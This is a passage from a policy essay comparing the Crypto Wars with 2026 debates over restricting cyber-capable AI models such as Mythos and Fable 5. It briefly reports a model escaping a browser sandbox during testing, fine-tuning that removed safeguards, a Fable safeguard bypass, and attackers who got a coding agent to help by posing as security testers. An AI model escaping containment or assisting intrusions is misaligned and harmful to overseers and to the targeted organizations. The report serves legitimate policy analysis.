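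American companies must report any child sexual abuse they find on their services to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Reported incidents fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, the largest drop since NCMEC began counting. IBTimes UK reported that Meta accounted for 6.9 million of the fall. The timing fits Messenger's switch to end-to-end encryption in December 2023, after which Meta could no longer scan the messages.

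Companies had also started to combine many reports of the same viral image into one. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* gives both this bundling and Meta's encryption as reasons for the drop in reports, but the fall of 7 million incidents already accounts for bundling. Other changes also affected the numbers. The NZ Herald reported a 20 percent drop in reports from X, Google, Discord and Microsoft. Changes in the law can have an even larger effect. When EU privacy rules stopped companies from scanning voluntarily in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026).

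The total for 2025 does not show that the problem has passed. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon about material in AI training data and gave police nothing to act on. Reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158 percent, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report them.

Police do not necessarily lose a case each time a report is lost. Fewer than half the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent. An internal Meta document, which IBTimes UK quoted from a court filing, gives a closer measure of the harm. It warned that the company would have been unable to volunteer data to police in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 sextortion cases, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. Police might have learned of some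 of these cases in other ways, but probably not all.

Encrypted services can still find some abuse. WhatsApp was among the four platforms that sent the most abuse reports in 2023, although it had encrypted its messages for seven years. It can examine profile and group photos, which are not end-to-end encrypted, and messages that a recipient reports.

Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, distinguishes illegal incidents from those that companies detect, those they report, and those that give police a new lead. Published figures mostly cover reports. Meta's encryption has very probably deprived police of a substantial number of leads, but nobody can tell from these totals how many children it left in danger.

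### Metadata, backups and hacked phones

Investigators have partly made up for the messages they cannot read by using account records and backups. An internal FBI guide from January 2021, which a transparency group later obtained, listed what each messaging company could provide with the right legal papers. WhatsApp could tell agents whom a suspect was messaging, with updates every 15 minutes, but could not provide the content of the messages. Apple could hand over the keys to a suspect's iCloud backup, which often contained the messages themselves. Signal could provide only the dates when an account was created and last used.

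Phone companies also know roughly where a phone is. When the FBI investigated a series of armed robberies around Detroit, they gave it 12,898 location records for one suspect, Timothy Carpenter, covering 127 days. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for records like these. A phone tap in the 1970s could not have produced such a history, so investigators gained some kinds of evidence while losing others.

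Police can also hack a device and read the data before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. In early 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a child abuse site on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Agents kept the site running for about two weeks and used it to send visitors' computers a program that revealed their locations. By May 2017 the FBI had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 55 American children identified or rescued. But prosecutors dropped one case rather than tell the defence how the program worked. Keeping a flaw secret also leaves criminals able to exploit it.

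European police used similar methods on encrypted phones that criminals favoured. In 2020 French police, working with the Dutch, put software on phones from EncroChat, a company with about 60,000 users, and copied messages from them for more than two months. By June 2023, investigators in many countries had used the messages to arrest 6,558 people. Belgian, Dutch and French police then got into a rival service, Sky ECC, and by February 2021 were reading about 70,000 users' messages in real time.

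The FBI went further and secretly ran its own phone service, ANOM, with help from Australian police. Its app attached a hidden key to every message so that investigators could decrypt a copy, much as Lotus had once given the NSA part of each key. Criminal groups in over 100 countries got more than 12,000 of the phones. In June 2021, after reading about 27 million messages, police announced more than 800 arrests.

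These operations got around strong encryption on a large scale without weakening the apps that everyone else used. They also took national police forces years of work, and they depended on the phones coming from small companies whose customers police believed to be mostly criminals. A detective with one locked phone in an ordinary burglary case cannot run such an operation, but may be able to buy a tool that extracts the phone's data. Upturn, a research group, found in 2020 that more than 2,000 American police agencies had bought such tools.

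### Encryption alongside commercial surveillance

Many of these substitutes depend on the large amount of readable data that companies keep. Whittaker traces this to the 1990s and argues that the end of the Crypto Wars served "to trade privacy for encryption". In 1997, two years before it announced the end of most export controls, the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and set no limits on how companies could monitor their customers. Companies then encrypted what their business required, so they quickly protected payments, but large email providers never made PGP a standard feature. Governments could avoid a public fight over encryption by asking the companies for data instead.

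Whittaker cites Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison for two years after helping her teenage daughter end a pregnancy. Meta had given police the pair's unencrypted Messenger conversations. Whittaker connects the case to the Supreme Court's June 2022 abortion ruling, although the abortion took place that April and broke an older state law. The case still illustrates the conflict well, because police would describe the messages as lawfully obtained evidence, while Whittaker sees them as proof that people were not safe.

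Daniel Bernstein, replying on the cr.yp.to blog, objected to blaming the campaign against export controls for corporate surveillance, though he did not dispute that companies watch people. Credit bureaus and marketing firms were compiling files on Americans by the 1960s, and telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. He asked how keeping encryption weak would have prevented any of this. Whittaker does not identify a convincing mechanism, and she concedes that she has "no hard proof" that officials gave up control of encryption because they expected to get data from companies. She makes a better case that strong encryption and mass commercial surveillance developed together, since encrypting data on its way to a company does not limit what the company does with it.

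### How much credit diffusion deserves

How strongly this record supports diffusion, meaning that anyone may obtain, inspect and use the technology, depends on what it is compared with. If governments had kept ordinary people on 40-bit keys, those people would have lost nearly all the protection, so diffusion deserves most of the credit compared with that policy. Strong encryption with keys held in escrow for official access would still have stopped Firesheep and protected stolen laptops, as long as nobody stole the keys. The added benefit of leaving out official access is smaller and harder to measure. It is mainly protection from governments that can obtain the keys, from dishonest insiders and from theft of the keys.

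Legal freedom was also not enough to make encryption widespread. Anyone in America could use PGP from 1991, but few did. Most people got strong encryption when a handful of companies turned it on for them. WhatsApp and Apple could do this for hundreds of millions of users because they controlled their own software, but they built on published ciphers and protocols, which they could inspect and use without a government's permission. A nonprofit with about a dozen employees could also supply certificates to much of the web. The open availability of the technology made widespread encryption possible, and central control over popular products explains much of how quickly it spread.

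Better data could separate these effects. Meta took months to extend default encryption to all Messenger users, so it could compare people who received it early with similar people who received it late, counting how many had their messages stolen and how many reports led police to a child. For each locked phone or encrypted wiretap, prosecutors could record the crime, whether police eventually read the data, what other evidence they had and how the case ended. Companies that report a breach could say whether the stolen data was encrypted and, if so, how the thieves got past the encryption. Outsiders would still not know how much intelligence governments lost when traffic on the cables they tapped became encrypted.

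## The positions on who should hold defensive AI

The companies that made strong encryption the default built on ciphers that anyone could inspect and use, whereas the developers of the most capable AI models have kept much more control over their technology. By 2026 the best models could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them, and their developers were choosing who could use that ability. The main positions differ over whether developers should make that choice at all and, if so, for how long.

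### An early comparison with encryption

In February 2017, researchers met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. They included Ross Anderson, who had helped write the 1997 report on key recovery. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the results a year later. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, who later helped found its rival Anthropic.

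Brundage and colleagues listed four similarities between AI and cryptography. Both run on general-purpose computers, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments might therefore try to reuse the controls they had applied to encryption, but Brundage and colleagues warned that it might be better not to, or at least to do so with great care. The first similarity has since weakened, because training a leading model now takes large numbers of specialized chips, which governments can count and track.

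They did not conclude that developers should publish everything. They asked whether a developer could keep a model on its own computers and set conditions for customers' use, and whether developers could share automated hacking abilities only with organizations that met security standards and accepted inspections. They also considered chips that would prevent anyone from copying a model without deleting the original, and asked how to distribute defensive tools widely. Some people at the workshop thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI. Most of today's positions develop one of these ideas.

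### Vetted access first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company had used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public.

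The case for this approach depends on timing. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a software maker has to confirm each report, write a fix and get people to install it. If everyone got the model at once, attackers could exploit many flaws before the fixes arrived. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A head start lets defenders fix flaws first. It also protects people who never use the model, because they run the partners' software. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

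For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details. Once it releases the details, anyone can hash them and confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. In October it opened applications for three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

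| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

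An individual applicant needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic generally retains users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. Judge Fletcher objected to officials having similar discretion over licenses for encryption code, but she relied on the First Amendment, which restrains governments rather than companies.

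OpenAI began with a broader programme. In April 2026 it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had verified their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). SecurityBrief reported that the company hoped automated checks would spare it from deciding case by case who should be allowed to defend a system. In August it gave vetted defenders a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that leading models had refused requests from many of them.

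OpenAI became more restrictive with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the first time the company had given any model that rating. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. During testing, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its advanced security features to a small group of testers, then extend them to verified defenders. It admitted that the safeguards would at first obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately intended.

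OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers sales of defensive tools a critical source of revenue. That gives it a reason to admit more defenders, but also to keep the model on its own servers, where it can charge for each use.

Neither company's announcement mentions the history of encryption. The best precedent for the companies is how IBM and the NSA quietly strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, long before the public knew of the attack. Outsiders could not check that work, but Glasswing's fixes are easier to check, at least in open-source software, where anyone can read the repaired code.

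### A coalition of democracies

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace on its own. An autocracy that got ahead could use it to dominate other countries and to watch and control its own citizens. He therefore proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily.

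The coalition would protect its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until even its main adversaries were better off accepting than competing. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

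The entente covers far more than software security, but Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its case for Glasswing, arguing that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. The entente differs from vetted access in that it is limited to selected countries rather than selected organizations, and it could last much longer.

Amodei drew his comparison with nuclear technology, not encryption. His proposal is closer to CoCom's Cold War export controls than to the attempts to restrain cryptographers' papers. Because nobody can copy a chip over the internet, a supporter can accept that PGP escaped export controls and still expect controls on chips to work.

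The promise to share is harder to rely on. The CIA sold rigged Crypto AG machines even to friendly governments. Members of an AI coalition would likewise depend on decisions made in Washington. The White House showed this risk in June 2026, when it imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two new Anthropic models. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued that such orders give other countries a reason to choose Chinese AI. That would weaken the entente, which needs other countries to prefer its offer.

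### Protective technology for everyone

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, would base the choice on the type of technology rather than on who uses it. In *My Techno-Optimism* (November 2023), he argued that some inventions mainly help people protect themselves, while others mainly help them attack or control one another. He wanted society to speed up development of the protective kind and make it widely available. He called this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential.

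Buterin counted protection against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation as defensive technology. Better indoor air filters, for example, protect people from engineered viruses and the flu, and are of little use to an attacker. He expected people to be freer in a world with many such defences, because they would not need a powerful protector who might later turn on them.

He had the same worry about plans for a single trusted group to develop advanced AI. In nine Twitter polls, he asked followers whether they would rather delay such AI by ten years or let one group monopolize it. The majority chose the delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers don't represent the general public, but the polls show that some people who like new technology fear a monopoly more than a delay.

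Buterin takes encryption as a model. In a 2016 essay on the design of Ethereum, he wrote that cryptography was one of the few fields in which the defender still had a large advantage, since an ordinary person's keys could withstand an attack even by a government. He considered it the heart of cypherpunk philosophy to use that advantage to protect individual freedom. Like Hughes, he wants people to write protective software and give it away. But Hughes opposed all regulation of encryption, while Buterin accepts that society may need to slow down some technologies.

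In January 2025, in *d/acc: One Year Later*, Vitalik Buterin suggested making users, and perhaps developers and owners, legally liable for harm that AI causes. If that was not enough, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that stopped them unless three international bodies signed an approval each week. The approval would work for every machine or for none, so the signatories could not use it to favour their friends.

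Brundage and colleagues identified a practical reason to spread defences widely. Small companies, poorer governments and individuals cannot build their own, so they need protection that comes with the products they already use or costs very little. Large technology companies could supply it, but this would make customers more dependent on them. Nonprofits could also supply it, as Let's Encrypt did for web encryption.

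An AI model that finds software flaws does not fit neatly into Buterin's scheme, because people can use its findings to repair a program or to attack it. A tool that proves a program free of certain errors fits much better. A supporter of d/acc could therefore want everyone to have such proof tools and still hesitate to publish a model like Mythos.

### Open weights and concentrated power

Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes from the perspective of countries that cannot train a leading model. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, so most countries have to use a model run by a foreign company or download an open-weight one. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that blocking downloads would make these countries more dependent and push users towards providers that nobody supervises.

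His evidence for this displacement is mixed. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, which shows that some buyers evade controls. He also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. But these were workplace bans on public tools, so the employees' behaviour is weak evidence of whether a hacker denied Mythos could find an equivalent.

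Gomes accepts that open weights are risky, because users can remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training. He points out that keeping the weights private does not solve this if customers can still train the model. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it through OpenAI's paid service on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

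He uses the Crypto Wars to argue for a different kind of control, in which governments control the chips that run AI models. In his view, export controls work reasonably well on physical goods but failed on encryption because people could copy the code. Model weights are also files, so he thinks they "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Under his proposal, new chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and periodically prove that they were following the rules. A chip that missed a check would lose some of its abilities but would not shut down at once.

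Gomes overstates the failure of the encryption controls, which probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary web users by about five years. That delay might encourage a developer who wanted only a year's head start. The Crypto Wars also included an attempt at hardware control, the tamper-resistant Clipper chip, which failed partly because nobody had to buy it. Gomes recognizes that the main obstacle is getting manufacturers to cooperate, and suggests easing export restrictions for those that do. The Clinton administration offered similar terms for key recovery, with little success. Nvidia's dominance in AI chips might make cooperation easier this time, but older chips without the controls would keep working for years.

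His proposal is also less open than its title suggests. For the most capable models, the chips would prevent unauthorized copying and tie each copy to approved hardware. Anyone could download and freely run a smaller model, but a model like Mythos would remain under these controls. Gomes knows that governments could use such chips to spy on researchers or punish rivals. He would require approval from several parties for any enforcement, a public record of each action, and rules that expire unless governments renew them.

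The Stimson Center objects more directly to the power that restrictions give to a few companies and American agencies. In a commentary, it conceded that temporary limits may have been right for Mythos but warned against making them a habit. One example is Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic released to the public in June with extra safeguards. When the safeguards detected a risky request, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic normally told users about the switch, but not when the system detected a possible attempt to train another model on Fable's answers. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days after the release. Many users of export-grade browsers also had a weaker version without knowing it, and for much longer.

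The commentary instead proposes spending more on systems that can withstand attacks, especially on faster repairs, and continued support for open models that outsiders can examine. It criticizes the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency while tightening control of AI. But restricting a model does not necessarily take money from repairs. Anthropic, for example, launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

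Vetting also gives AI companies influence over competition among security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described access to models as a new source of advantage for these firms, alongside talent and data. A firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away may lose business to one they accept, even if its staff are just as trustworthy.

### Where they disagree about the facts

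Some of these differences are about values, such as how much to trust the American government. Others depend on facts that people could check.

The case for a head start assumes that attackers will not get an equivalent model too soon. Anthropic expected the gap to last 6 to 12 months, and the Stimson Center expected an open version of Mythos within a year. Because these forecasts are close, the argument is largely about what defenders can do in the meantime. Amodei's entente needs chip restrictions to preserve a longer lead.

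By June 2026, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic later set aside $35 million in credits to help open-source projects with this work, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The number of flaws found does not show whether the head start worked. A better measure would be the share that partners had fixed and users had patched before attackers could find the same flaws with another model.

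Supporters of wider access think the excluded defenders would find and fix many flaws that the selected ones miss. The developers fear that attackers would gain more from a public release than defenders would. Both could be right at different times, if a release is dangerous while old flaws remain and mostly helpful once defenders have fixed them.

There is also little evidence yet on how the companies choose among applicants. If they published how many they rejected, from which countries and for what reasons, outsiders could judge whether vetting keeps out attackers or mainly excludes small firms and foreigners. It is not yet known whether governments can make chip controls hard to evade without making them easy to abuse.

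## Whether access to AI models can be restricted

The best test so far of whether a government can restrict access to an AI model began in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to keep foreigners from using either model. Graylin and Rosenwasser noted in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

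### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic received the order in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, though it kept its other models running.

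The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Press coverage also suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautioned that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

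In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the bypass had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, so it thought the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a transparent process.

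Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result. But Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than one hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

Anthropic assumes in its argument that the government should control a model only if it gives an adversary something new. Hoefer contrasts this with controlling any model that has a dangerous ability, whether or not others have it. The broader test would be easier for officials to apply and would keep them from waiting until an ability had already spread, but it could cover almost every leading model. In the 1990s, Philip Karn made an argument like Anthropic's about ciphers already available abroad,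 and Judge Richey refused to consider it.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and the company restored the model to approved American organizations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for testing them and prompt notice of serious bypasses.

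The two sides settled the matter in private letters. The Center for Data Innovation complained in *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) that this left no published standard for what had triggered the order or satisfied the government. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that the administration had also extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kahn had already concluded in mid-June, in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026), that the United States had a licensing regime but did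 not want to admit it.

### Whether using a model is an export

In the 1990s, officials could argue that someone who put an encryption program on the internet had exported it, because people abroad could download a copy. But when a customer in Paris uses Fable, only the customer's question and the model's answer cross the border.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter after Bloomberg published it. The Commerce Department had cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to nearly all foreigners. Another rule treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable never see its weights, and the department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It had also treated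 cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

The government could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the release rule exempts compiled programs, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein was more willing to call the order legally plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. That would be a stronger justification for blocking those answers than for blocking all foreign use.

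In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, much as it had relaxed the encryption rules before an appeals court could rehear Daniel Bernstein's case.

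These doubts did not delay the order. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public comment. It had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security.

### Enforcement in the 1990s and in 2026

The Customs Service investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years without removing PGP from anyone's computer. With one letter, the Commerce Department was able to withdraw a model within a few hours, even though Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But the encryption rules separated Americans from foreigners more precisely. They let Netscape sell Americans a full-strength browser, while the 2026 order caused Americans to lose access even though it applied only to foreigners.

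A provider can also give access to the wrong people. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. The group used ordinary commercial accounts and got the model to help by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign because it could see what its customers were doing, whereas Zimmermann could not see what PGP's users were doing. By the time Anthropic detected it, however, the group had already broken into some of the organizations.

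One programmer could write a substitute for an encryption program, but a substitute for a leading AI model is much harder to build. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) collect figures on the cost in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed. The research group Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run for a leading model had grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such models.

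However, the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Better training methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival would need about 35 percent as much computing power after one year and about 4 percent after three. A country that cannot keep up with the leaders could therefore still build something close to last year's model.

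Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them as freely as PGP. Woodward and Rogoyski, like Gomes, therefore think open-weight models raise the same problem for export controls as encryption did.

Unlike the encryption controls, though, restricting access to the most capable AI model stops even determined users, as long as nobody has published an equivalent and they cannot get an account under false pretences.

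### How long a restriction might hold

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

The institute compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute considered the longer attacks weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. It also thought its results slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

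All of these closed models predate Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI said those two brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, and that it could not use its estimate to predict how soon open models would make similar jumps.

A first indication came on 23 July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

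The gap was wider when models were tested on writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Some of the test conditions made the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route for the attack. The testers also gave each model its first foothold. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have helped an attacker less. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers ran only some of their usual tests and based its overall score on the browser test alone.

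Kimi K3 appeared about three months after Mythos Preview, so the lag behind the newest American models was probably at least three months in July. It may turn out to be much longer than seven months. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Export controls probably delayed strong encryption in web browsers by about five years. If the lag stays between 4 and 7 months, it will be roughly a tenth as long. A government that restricted every new model could keep renewing a lead of that length, but each ability would still reach the public within months. The lag existed before the June order because American companies were keeping their best models closed for their own reasons, so it does not measure the effect of government restrictions.

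### What the shutdown cost

Critics said the order had taken a tool away from defenders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, argued that the shutdown had not improved safety. Approved American organizations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Woodward and Rogoyski added that businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop mid-task.

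The damage to security was probably modest, because both models had been available for only three days. Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so Glasswing's partners should still have had Mythos Preview. They had already used it to find more flaws than they could quickly fix. No one has publicly identified a break-in that Mythos 5 would have prevented during the shutdown. A ban could do far more harm if it came a year after release, when hospitals or power companies depended on the model.

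There is better evidence that the order alarmed allied governments. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts at the G7 summit to renegotiate a scheme giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. In *The Anthropic episode*, the French legal scholar Christakis argued against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe, since it may have reflected a genuine security concern.

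Christakis may be right about the motive, but an ally can lose access even if nobody means to harm it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington.

Most countries cannot do the same with AI. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to run open-weight models on computers they control instead of trying to train a leading model. They estimate that running open-weight models this way would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would protect a country from a sudden shutdown, but its defenders would have weaker models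 than the best available.

It is harder to establish whether the order drove customers to Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that people could use it across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on one from China's Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that none of this was a coincidence. The developers may well have chosen their release dates or slogans in response to the order, but they could not have trained a competitive model in a day or two.

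Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. This growth began well over a year before the order. Price is an obvious alternative explanation, since Gordon (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $3.48 for the same amount of output that cost $50 from Fable.

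CEPA, a Washington think tank, said European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. Monthly customer numbers by country from before and after 12 June would show whether many of them switched. Anthropic and its competitors have those numbers, but the critics did not cite any.

### Controls on weights and chips

The government had earlier tried to control models through a general rule. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It also divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got favourable treatment, countries under an American arms embargo got almost no access, and the rest faced limits on how much computing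 power they could import.

The rule did not cover open-weight models, as Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* explains. A control on closed weights can stop a company from sending a copy of its model abroad but does not affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. The June 2026 order went much further.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department did not formally remove most of it, including the control on weights, until 19 November 2026. Many accounts treat the 2025 announcement as the repeal.

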